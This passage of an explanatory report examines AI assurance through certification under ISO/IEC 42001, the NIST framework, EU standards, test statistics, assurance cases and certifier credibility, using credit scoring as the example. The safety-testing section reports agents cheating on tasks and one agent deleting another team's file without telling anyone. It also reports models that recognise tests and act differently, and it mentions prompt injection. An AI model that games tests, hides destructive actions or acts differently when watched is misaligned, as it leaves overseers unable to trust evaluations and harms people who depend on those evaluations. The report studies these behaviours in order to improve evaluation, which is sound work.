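The lender records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. The lender may exclude a control because its risk assessment found the control unnecessary, which makes the process somewhat circular. For example, Annex A contains a control on giving outsiders a way to report a system's adverse effects. A lender that rates the harm from wrongful refusals as low, by its own criteria, might exclude this control and so receive fewer of the reports that could show the rating to be wrong. An auditor can challenge weak reasoning, but the lender writes the initial justification. Management must also approve any risk that remains after treatment.

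ISO/IEC acknowledge in a note that controls don't always have their intended effect, and the standard requires the lender to check. In an internal audit, the lender examines whether its management system conforms to the standard and to its own rules, and whether staff follow them. If the auditors find that nobody has compared the two groups' error rates since March, the lender has to run the missing comparisons, find out why they were missed, and fix the cause. It may hire an outside firm for the internal audit, but not the certifier that will judge it.

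The certifier follows ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), which adds rules on AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers. In the first stage of the audit, auditors review the lender's documents and readiness. In the second, they use interviews, observation and samples of records to examine whether the management system works in practice.

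Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the lender will withhold any confidential or sensitive information. ISO/IEC 42006 gives source code and raw data as examples. If the certifier decides that it can't adequately audit the management system without this information, the audit has to wait until the lender grants access. Otherwise the audit can go ahead, so a certifier may issue a certificate without seeing the model or the data behind it. In this example, the lender might not be able to show the model anyway, because the code belongs to the vendor.

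Under the general standard, the certifier returns for a surveillance audit at least once a year and for a full recertification every three years. If the vendor retrains the algorithm a month after an audit, the auditors might not return for most of a year. They would then examine how the lender handled the change, which isn't the same as testing whether the new version is accurate.

### What the certificate states

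The certificate lists the lender, the standard, the scope and the period of validity. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires it to identify the version of the statement of applicability on which the certification is based, and to include a notice that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services".

The certificate means that a certifier has audited how this part of the lender manages AI and found that it conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, given a particular list of controls. It doesn't include an error rate for the algorithm or a comparison of groups A and B. It is also not a finding that the lender obeys the law, that the vendor's product is sound or that any particular refusal was correct. A lender that puts "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" beside the name of its scoring product makes a claim that the certificate expressly doesn't support.

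Two lenders with very different tolerances for error can hold certificates that look the same. To tell them apart, a reader would need at least the statement of applicability, and probably the risk criteria too. The standard requires the lender to make the necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". A large business customer could insist on seeing them before signing a contract, but an applicant who was refused a loan has little leverage.

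Leaving out performance limits is defensible. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate people would tolerate in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so a general AI standard can't set one meaningful limit for every use. They propose that general standards supply common methods, while separate profiles for fields such as banking and health care set the limits. They are probably right, but this means that a lender with only a general certificate hasn't yet met any limit that someone else chose.

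The certificate is still useful evidence that somebody at the lender is responsible for AI, that the lender has considered the effects on applicants, and that it has a procedure for finding and correcting mistakes. For an algorithm that changes often, a working procedure may matter more than an excellent test result from two versions ago. In Hawley's terms, the certificate helps to show that the lender keeps its commitments, although the lender wrote many of them itself. The standard's introduction claims only that a conforming organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability" in its role.

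### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) covers many of the same topics but doesn't lead to a certificate. It divides the work into four functions. An organisation sets policies and assigns responsibilities (Govern); establishes what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong (Map); tests the system and tracks the risks (Measure); and decides what to do about them (Manage).

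A lender might discover while mapping that its training data include few self-employed people. It would then measure the error rate for self-employed applicants, and could manage the problem by sending their applications to a loan officer. If it has handled governance properly, everyone already knows who can order that change.

The framework divides each function into outcomes that an organisation should achieve. One outcome under Measure is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results. A lender that finds error rates of 1% for one group and 9% for another, and records them, has achieved this outcome. Whether the lender must then do anything depends on its risk tolerance, which the framework leaves it to determine.

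NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST's list names fairness, which TR 24028's examples do not, and security is only part of one item. The other characteristics depend on validity and reliability, since clear explanations don't make up for predictions that are mostly wrong. NIST acknowledges that the characteristics can conflict, for instance when a more accurate model is harder to explain, and leaves the organisation to resolve the conflict in context. It also holds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. This improves on the formula in its withdrawn draft, IR 8332, which let good security partly compensate for a total lack of accountability.

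The framework has no pass mark, and NIST doesn't certify organisations against it. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, an entry in a reference work on software quality, describes the framework as a risk management process rather than a fixed set of controls. A consultant could assess a lender and report that it is "aligned with NIST", but the consultant or the lender would have to decide what counts as aligned. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know which outcomes the consultant examined and what results it found.

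Version 1.0, which NIST published on 26 January 2023, is still current in December 2026. A notice on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* site says a revision is in progress, following a White House instruction of July 2025 to remove references to certain politically disputed topics. Newer US documents may also use different terms. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

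A regulator can ask for more within its own field. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises many US banks, and its framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026) covers the use of "SI" in credit decisions. Its headings include testing, performance monitoring, vendor risk and internal audit. Banks have a stronger reason to heed their examiners than to follow NIST's framework, which they can ignore without penalty.

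### European harmonised standards

In the European Union, following a standard listed in the Official Journal can give a vendor a presumption of conformity. Bisconti and Galisai explain that the vendor can then point to a method whose adequacy others have already evaluated, instead of defending every detail of its own approach. The vendor must still comply with the Act, and the presumption can fail if an authority shows that the algorithm doesn't meet the legal requirement.

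The presumption applies only to the extent that the standard matches the law. The standard's Z annex sets out which clause supports which legal provision, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check it. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely.

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't confer this presumption by itself, even though it is now a European standard. CEN approved it without modification on 13 March 2026, and its new prefix, "EN", shows that European standards bodies have adopted the text. The contents list of the European edition includes no Z annex to connect its clauses to the AI Act.

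ISO/IEC 42001 also differs from the Act in substance, because it applies to an organisation and lets it choose its own risk criteria, while the Act applies to particular AI systems and protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A vendor can't satisfy the Act by deciding that a risk to applicants is acceptable. CEN and CENELEC wrote their quality-management standard, EN 18286, to support the Act. A vendor with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could probably reuse much of its documentation, but it would still have to meet EN 18286 to benefit from the presumption of conformity.

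In late 2026 that benefit is still narrow, because EN 18286 supports only one article of the Act. For the other requirements on high-risk systems, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight, a credit-scoring vendor has to find its own way to demonstrate compliance.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include judging individuals' creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers. Drafters have 16 more months to finish the standards that matter most for lending.

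Even with a full set of harmonised standards, an outside assessor wouldn't necessarily check a system. The Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems check their own conformity through a procedure called internal control, which is first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's terms. Regulators can inspect the results, but an applicant who sees that a scoring product conforms to the Act can't tell from that whether anyone independent has tested it.

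### Ten instruments compared

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, an article that the Digital Trust Council published in July, compared ten instruments for governing AI. They chose one or more examples of each main type, aiming for variety rather than complete coverage. Besides the NIST framework, the EU AI Act's high-risk rules and ISO/IEC 42001, the sample includes UNESCO's recommendation and assessment tools, the OECD's principles and guidance, Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, IEEE's CertifAIEd certification, Microsoft's toolkit for responsible AI, a Stanford benchmark for language models called HELM Safety, and the Digital Trust Label, a consumer mark from the Swiss Digital Initiative. The researchers read the published documentation and rated each instrument as strong, partial or none on several dimensions. They write of eight dimensions,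 but their table of results has seven:

| Dimension | Rated strong | Rated partial | Rated none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | – | The other eight | ISO/IEC 42001, HELM Safety |
| Measurement | The other seven | OECD, EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 | – |
| Assurance | EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, CertifAIEd, Digital Trust Label | The other five | Microsoft |
| Lifecycle | NIST, EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 | The other seven | – |
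| Market signal | Digital Trust Label | EU AI Act, Canada, CertifAIEd | The other six |
| Credibility | The other eight | HELM Safety, Microsoft | – |
| Legitimacy | UNESCO | The other seven | HELM Safety, Microsoft |

None of the ten instruments scores "strong" for impact, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. A product could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, pass the EU's assessment for high-risk systems and align fully with NIST's framework without measurably benefiting its users. They also found that the people AI affects most have the least say in these instruments, though UNESCO's participatory method is a partial exception.

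ISO/IEC 42001 is rated "none" for impact even though it requires an impact assessment. That rating makes sense only if "impact" means evidence of actual good results, because the standard requires organisations to study possible consequences but not to show that anyone is better off. The ratings are judgements on a three-point scale, and another team might well have rated some of the many "partials" differently.

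The article openly argues for independent certification. It endorses no particular scheme, but one of its authors lists the Digital Trust Council as an affiliation, and it includes no statement of interests. Its choice of dimensions helps its case. Six of the ten instruments score "none" for market signalling, as expected, since most of them were never meant to be labels. The finding about benefit is more robust, at least for ISO/IEC 42001, because anyone can check it against the standard's requirements.

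It is less clear whether a standard should require evidence of benefit, since product-safety inspectors don't assess whether a toy is fun. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that a technology with documented risks needs a demonstrable benefit to justify them. This seems reasonable for lending, where applicants bear much of the risk and rarely choose the algorithm. A lender might show, for instance, that it now lends to more people who can repay than it did with its previous method.

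Such evidence would be hard to produce. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certification is feasible because leading AI companies already generate much of the necessary material, including test results, monitoring logs and incident records. They propose tiers, with higher tiers requiring stronger evidence of good outcomes. A small credit-scoring vendor may have far less of this material, and it would still have to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid.

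## How far tests and structured arguments support a claim about one system

A management-system certificate is evidence about an organisation, and one organisation can produce systems that behave very differently. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat to complete ordinary work. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report this.

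A certificate for how Google manages AI would be the same whichever of these two models a customer bought. The gap isn't only between an old generation and a new one, since Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs. The figures are rough, because Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios. For Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, the confidence interval is 1.2% to 7.8%. But uncertainty of that size can't explain a difference of more than 50 percentage points.

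Knowing the developer helps a little. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a buyer with no results for a particular model might reasonably start with those developers. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. The ranking also depends on which property is tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. A lender choosing between two scoring products from one certified vendor therefore needs results for each product on the property it cares about.

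### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose the lender worries that the algorithm treats a blank income field as an income of zero. The vendor runs 1,000 test applications with blank fields, and the algorithm handles every one correctly. This is evidence that the failure is rare, but it doesn't prove that it never happens.

If the algorithm fails each test with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

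| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures the bound allows among 2,000 such applications a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 1 every five years |

The bound means that if the failure rate were higher than 0.3%, 1,000 clean tests would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the vendor would then need nearly 1,600 tests to support the same claim.

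The vendor's main claim, that the algorithm makes the wrong decision for no more than 5% of applicants, is harder to support because errors occur. With 48 errors in 1,000 cases, the observed rate is 4.8%, but the upper bound on the true rate is about 6%. If the observed rate stayed at 4.8%, the vendor would need roughly 31,000 cases to bring the bound below 5%, which is more than 15 years of this lender's applications. At an observed rate of 4.0%, it would need only a little over 1,000. A vendor whose product barely meets a limit will therefore struggle to prove it.

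Mathematical proof can sometimes replace testing a sample of cases. Formal verification might prove that a higher income never lowers the credit score in any possible application, but it can't prove that people with high scores will repay.

### When test results stop applying

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the tests are independent and run under the conditions of use, and that the system doesn't change. Each of these assumptions can fail in lending.

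If the vendor made its 1,000 test applications by altering names and dates in 50 real ones, the tests are not independent. If none of the 50 original applicants was a seasonal worker, all 1,000 tests would miss a fault that affects only seasonal workers. In the worst case, the vendor has only 50 useful tests, which support a bound of 6%. Gray Swan has a milder form of this problem because it runs each variant of a scenario five times. The repeats show how consistently an agent behaves in that situation, but they are a poor substitute for testing more situations.

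A change in the mix of applicants can change the error rate even if the algorithm treats each kind of applicant exactly as before. Suppose it misjudges 4% of employees and 30% of self-employed people. If 3% of the test sample is self-employed, the overall error rate is 4.8%. If the lender then advertises to small traders and the self-employed share of applicants rises to 15%, the overall error rate becomes 7.9%.

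Drift is a gradual change in the data or in what the data predict. When interest rates rise, some borrowers who would have repaid last year will default, even though their applications look the same. A monthly comparison of new applications with the test sample would miss this change, and the lender might not find out until the loans go bad.

Updates can quickly make old test results irrelevant, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, ran a test about evading biosecurity screening on OpenAI's model. With an outer layer of biological filters switched off, the first variant rarely refused requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards, and those with full production safeguards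 refused throughout. Someone reading a test report that named only "GPT-6.2 Astra" could not tell which of these results applied.

Raza and colleagues therefore propose evaluating the system as people will use it, including its prompts, tools and safeguards. Their framework also requires a confidence interval for every score and discards a benchmark result if too many of the test items probably leaked into the model's training data.

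Even a count of zero failures is reliable only if the tester would have noticed a failure. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. If a monitor catches 80% of failures, 1,000 tests with no detected failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.38% instead of 0.3%. Testers can also count successes that wouldn't occur in real use. NIST describes agents that solve a task by finding information they wouldn't have in the setting that the test imitates.

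### Models that recognise tests

A system may also behave differently in tests than in real use if it can distinguish between them. A simple scoring formula can't, so it gives the same application the same score in both. The problem could arise if the lender used a language model to read payslips or to decide which refusals a person should review.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models up to five questions about each. They scored each record by the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROC is roughly the probability that a random test record gets a higher score than a random real one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model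 did best in each of the three commercial families, and developers have released stronger models since.

The measurement has weaknesses. Every model that judged the records rated those produced by Claude models as more like real use, and which model produced a record accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues correct for part of this. They also asked each model directly, which shows what it can recognise but not whether it would consider the question unprompted.

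Recognising a test matters only if a model behaves differently when it does so, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of language models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning raised the possibility of a test, and in 39% of the others. If it had raised the possibility in half of the episodes, the benchmark would have measured an unsafe rate of 31.5%, while the rate in real use, where nothing suggested a test, might be 39%. But recognising the test may not have caused the safer behaviour, because the most blatantly dangerous tasks may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse. In one episode the model wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the correct answer, then poured the liquid anyway.

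Developers take the problem seriously in their own documents. According to Transformer, a news site, OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to its change log that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI's researchers also write that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of this awareness but had similar results on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that the similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests are probably becoming more misleading.

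Outside evaluators face the same difficulty. Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, according to its statement in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help if the model recognises them all as tests. Even 30,000 clean results would then put an upper bound on its failure rate in recognisable tests, but not in ordinary use. An evaluator can't easily correct for this, because there is no single figure to adjust the results by. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that six ways of measuring evaluation awareness in open models barely agreed with one another. The paper recommends rewriting tests to resemble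 real use and varying their format. Monitoring the system after release, when the tasks are real, would also help.

### An assurance case for the loan algorithm

Test results support a claim about next year's applicants only when combined with an argument. An assurance case is a written version of that argument. It breaks the main claim into sub-claims, links each to evidence, and lists the assumptions behind that evidence.

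Suppose the lender had 2,000 applicants last year. The algorithm recommended approving 1,900, of whom 30 defaulted, and refusing 100. A wrong decision means approving someone who defaults or refusing someone who would have repaid. A small assurance case might look like this:

| Part | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Over the next 12 months, version 3 makes a wrong decision for no more than 5% of this lender's applicants | The four sub-claims | Nothing else could raise the error rate much |
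| Sub-claim 1 | Version 3 met the limit last year | 30 defaults among 1,900 approvals, plus an estimate of wrongful refusals | Most defaults show up within the year |
| Sub-claim 2 | Next year's applicants will resemble last year's | Monthly comparisons of income, job and age | The economy stays fairly stable |
| Sub-claim 3 | The lender runs the version that the assessor tested | Change log and a digital fingerprint of the software | The outside data it uses keep the same format and meaning |
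| Sub-claim 4 | Staff enter complete data | No gaps in a random sample of 300 applications | A rate of gaps below 1% does little harm |

Setting out the argument shows how quickly doubts accumulate. If the lender is 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 81% sure that all of them are true.

A defeater is a reason the argument could fail even though the evidence is accurate. The most serious one here is that the lender doesn't know how many of the 100 people marked for refusal would have repaid. If none would have, the algorithm made 30 wrong decisions, an error rate of 1.5%. If all would have, it made 130, or 6.5%, which would cast doubt on the top claim.

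The lender can answer this defeater with an experiment. Suppose that last year it gave small loans to a random 50 of the 100, and 20 of them repaid. Then about 40 of the 100 would have repaid, for a total of 70 wrong decisions, or 3.5%. Allowing for chance, the upper bound is about 4.4%, so sub-claim 1 still holds. The experiment is expensive, because it produced as many defaults as all 1,900 approvals did. It also leaves a smaller doubt, since a small loan may be easier to repay than the one the applicant asked for.

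The case does not establish whether the errors fall mainly on group B. Establishing that would require a separate top claim.

### What the standard and safety-case practice add

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 is an international standard on assurance for systems and software. Its second part requires an assurance case to include a top claim about a property of a system, the argument and evidence for that claim, and explicit assumptions. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an assurance case concerns one system. However, the standard does not set requirements for the quality of these contents, so a lender could conform with a well-organized case that rests on a very poor sample. A critic who reads the case can still see the sample and object to it.

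Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long used safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. Britain began to require them for offshore installations in the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 killed 167 people. The operator has to argue that its installation is safe, which demands more thought than working through a regulator's checklist. It also has to revise the case when the installation or its use changes. A lender would likewise have to revise its case for a new version of the algorithm or a new type of loan. AI developers now write safety cases too. Li and colleagues point out that evaluations are the main evidence in them, so models that recognise tests are a problem for these cases as well.

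Safety cases also invite confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to stop when they have enough. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and argued that engineers should instead look for ways a system could be unsafe.

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died, although the fleet had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence that such fires had been rare, but it couldn't show that the design was sound or that an ageing aircraft would remain safe.

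Defeaters partly address confirmation bias, because they oblige authors to record reasons why their case might be wrong. The authors can still pick easy ones, so it is better for a separate team to search for them, provided the team is honest and has access to the system. Confirmation bias is a good reason to distrust a case that nobody has challenged. But people preparing for a certification audit have the same bias, and a certificate gives outsiders much less to challenge than a case does.

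### A self-certification of emotion recognition

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald assessed and improved an AI system themselves, and reported the results in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (January 2026). The system is part of RIOT, an art installation whose film changes according to the emotions that software detects in a viewer's face. Emotion recognition is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, even in art.

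Autischer and colleagues used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It is a long questionnaire that leads an assessor from criteria to evidence, and then to an argument that the system meets the criteria, much as an assurance case does. The catalogue covers fairness, reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers assessed only reliability and fairness, and lacked the time to assess some other dimensions that carried a similar risk.

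Autischer and colleagues first rebuilt the model because the original software was no longer in development. It identified the right emotion out of four in about 54% of images, well above the 25% expected from guessing. But its average confidence was only 27%, and its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, was 1.38 out of a maximum of 1.39 for four options. The model was giving all four emotions nearly equal probability, even when its first choice was right. They conclude that it was undependable. The low confidence doesn't make the model less accurate, but it means that nobody could use the model's confidence to pick out doubtful cases. The accuracy figure in the documentation didn't show this problem.

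They also had no record of the age, sex or race of the people in the images, so they couldn't assess fairness. They used another algorithm to label the faces, added more images, and trained a larger model. Its accuracy was 68.19%, above the 60% target, and its average confidence rose to 78.7%. The researchers count the higher confidence as an improvement, but if the average covers all predictions, the new model is overconfident by about 10 percentage points.

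The fairness results depended heavily on what the researchers would accept. Accuracy was 69.78% for women and 66.22% for men. It was nearly 70% for white people, 67% for Asian people and 62% for African-American people, and the researchers judged these gaps acceptable. For people over 70 it was 45.61%, far below both the other age groups and the 60% target. The researchers couldn't find enough images of older people to fix this, and reasoned that older people weren't the installation's main audience. They still concluded that the system met the fairness criteria, but warned that other uses would require a solution first. A regulator would probably object if a lender applied the same reasoning to elderly applicants.

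The researchers tested the model on existing collections of face images, with simulated darkness, blur and head coverings, so its accuracy on visitors in front of the installation's own camera is still an assumption. They also acknowledge that the assessment was not done by an independent third party.

They also could not show that the system complied with the AI Act. The harmonised standards were not ready, and the Fraunhofer catalogue is not one of them. The law also requires a quality management system, monitoring after release and a formal conformity assessment, and the catalogue cannot replace any of these.

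## Whether the certifier can be believed

Autischer and colleagues published their own system's weaknesses, including its poor accuracy for older people. A vendor has less reason to be so frank, so buyers look for an independent assessor. But an assessor can be careless, short of information or reluctant to upset a client, and a buyer can't detect these problems from the certificate alone.

### What a pass is worth

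Suppose a lender is choosing among credit-scoring products and thinks that 60% of them are trustworthy. A certifier passes 95% of the trustworthy ones. How far a pass should raise the lender's confidence depends on how many untrustworthy products also pass. Out of 1,000 products, 600 are trustworthy, of which 570 pass, and 400 are not:

| Share of untrustworthy products that pass | Number that pass | Chance that a product that passed is trustworthy | Chance that a product that failed is trustworthy |
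|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 570 of 590, or 97% | 30 of 410, or 7% |
| 50% | 200 | 570 of 770, or 74% | 30 of 230, or 13% |
| 90% | 360 | 570 of 930, or 61% | 30 of 70, or 43% |

If 90% of untrustworthy products pass, the certificate raises the lender's confidence by about one percentage point.

Under Bayes' rule, the lender multiplies the starting odds of 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1, by the ratio of the two pass rates. If the rates are 95% and 5%, the ratio is 19 and the odds rise to 28.5 to 1. If they are 95% and 90%, the ratio is about 1.06 and the odds rise only to about 1.6 to 1.

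A certificate's value therefore depends mainly on how often the certifier rejects untrustworthy products. Suppose half of them pass. If the certifier stops rejecting trustworthy products by mistake, the lender's confidence in a certified product rises only from 74% to 75%. If it instead halves the number of untrustworthy products that pass, confidence rises to 85%.

A lender could ask a certifier how many products it has failed. A low number is not necessarily a bad sign, because certifiers normally let clients correct problems before the final decision, and a product that improves this way is a success. A certifier that has never found a serious problem is more worrying.

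The products that apply for certification may also be worse than average. If only 40% of them are trustworthy and half of the untrustworthy ones pass, a certified product has a 56% chance of being trustworthy. The lender should then trust it less than a product picked at random.

### Lemons and privacy seals

Economists call it adverse selection when the worst products are the most likely to be offered. The idea owes much to George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose a good scoring product is worth £100,000 a year to a lender and a bad one £40,000, and half of the products are good. A lender that can't tell them apart will pay up to the average, £70,000. If a good product costs £80,000 a year to maintain, its vendor withdraws it, leaving only bad products, for which lenders will pay no more than £40,000. The good products disappear even though lenders would have paid enough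 to keep them on the market if they could have identified them. Researchers have since studied this problem in an experiment with AI users.

A certificate can prevent this if bad products can't easily get one. Otherwise, the vendors of bad products may be the most eager to get certified, because a vendor with a good reputation has less need to rely on the certifier's.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, looked for this effect in the seals that websites display to reassure visitors. The study covered about half a million popular sites and two sellers of privacy seals, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. Edelman judged which sites deserved trust using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to each site with a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed any programs the site offered and scanned for spyware.

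| Sites | Passed SiteAdvisor's tests | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe had certified 0.38% of the sites that failed and 0.17% of those that passed, so its seal was a reason to trust a site less. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

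Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules didn't restrict. A site could follow the rules and still send its visitors a lot of junk mail. This weakens any charge that TRUSTe misapplied its own standard, but many visitors probably took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general, so it misled them even if TRUSTe applied its rules correctly.

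TRUSTe replied that, as an accreditation programme, it "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy", whereas SiteAdvisor sometimes erred in the other direction. TRUSTe was in effect choosing to accept false passes, the error that does most to make a certificate worthless. It also had a financial reason to do so, because it charged sites up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing by turning one away. By Edelman's count, TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and decided that none of them required a member to change anything.

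BBBOnLine checked sites more carefully, requiring them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Edelman says its seal has limited positive value, but a count as low as three failures among 287 sites could easily be luck. Among sites with downloads or forms, the seal's estimated effect is negative, though not statistically significant. The checks were also slow, and BBBOnLine later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

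Edelman suggests that worthless seals survive because some people are slow to learn to ignore them, or never learn. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. The early members' good reputation may have helped to sell seals to worse sites.

### How bad systems pass

TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves. ISO certifiers interview staff and sample records, but they face some of the same pressures. A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays its certifier. A certifier known for strictness may lose business to an easier one, and the borrowers a lax audit would harm aren't customers of either.

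The client also proposes the scope of the audit. If the scope leaves out loan scoring, a reader who cares about loans may learn no more from the certificate than from a false pass, even if the auditors did everything right.

Vague criteria make it hard to fail anyone. An auditor can show that an error rate of 6% exceeds a limit of 5%, but will struggle to prove that a client's monitoring isn't "appropriate". Skilled assessors are scarce too. Someone who has audited quality manuals for 20 years may not notice that test cases leaked into a model's training data, and people who would notice can often earn more by building models.

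In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power explained how audits can mislead even when nobody is greedy or incompetent. Examining work directly is slow and expensive, so auditors increasingly examine an organisation's own system for controlling its work. The organisation responds by producing the records that auditors want. Everyone takes comfort from the audit, but the records may have little to do with the work, and few of the people involved have an interest in finding out. Power called such audits "rituals of verification". The description fits a bad ISO/IEC 42001 audit well, but Power described a tendency and did not estimate how many bad organisations pass.

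The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received its products. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved PIP's quality system and visited regularly, but it announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

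A German patient sued the certifier, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such certifiers did not have to inspect devices, read business records or arrive unannounced unless they had evidence that a device might not comply. The EU has since made unannounced audits compulsory for medical devices. Nothing comparable protects a bank's customers if the bank shows its auditors a well-documented version of an algorithm and uses another.

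### Certificates that went with better conduct

Other certificates have a better record. David Levine and Michael Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, with similar companies that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, though their total injury costs did not. The study didn't measure whether the companies' products were any better.

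In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined ISO 14001, the environmental standard, at more than 3,000 major sources of air pollution in the United States. They found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after controlling for each facility's earlier emissions and legal record. ISO 14001 is probably the closest parallel to ISO/IEC 42001, because it is also a management-system standard that sets no limit on results and gives certifiers little power to punish.

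In both studies the companies chose whether to adopt the standard. Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certificates and also more likely to thrive or pollute less, and statistical adjustments can't rule this out. A certificate is a useful signal to someone reading it whether certification improves companies or merely attracts good ones. The difference matters much more to a government considering compulsory certification, because a certificate that works only by attracting good companies will stop working when every company has to get one.

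Government inspectors also monitored the polluting facilities. Lenders have regulators too, but applicants have no published figures on wrongful refusals to compare with a certificate.
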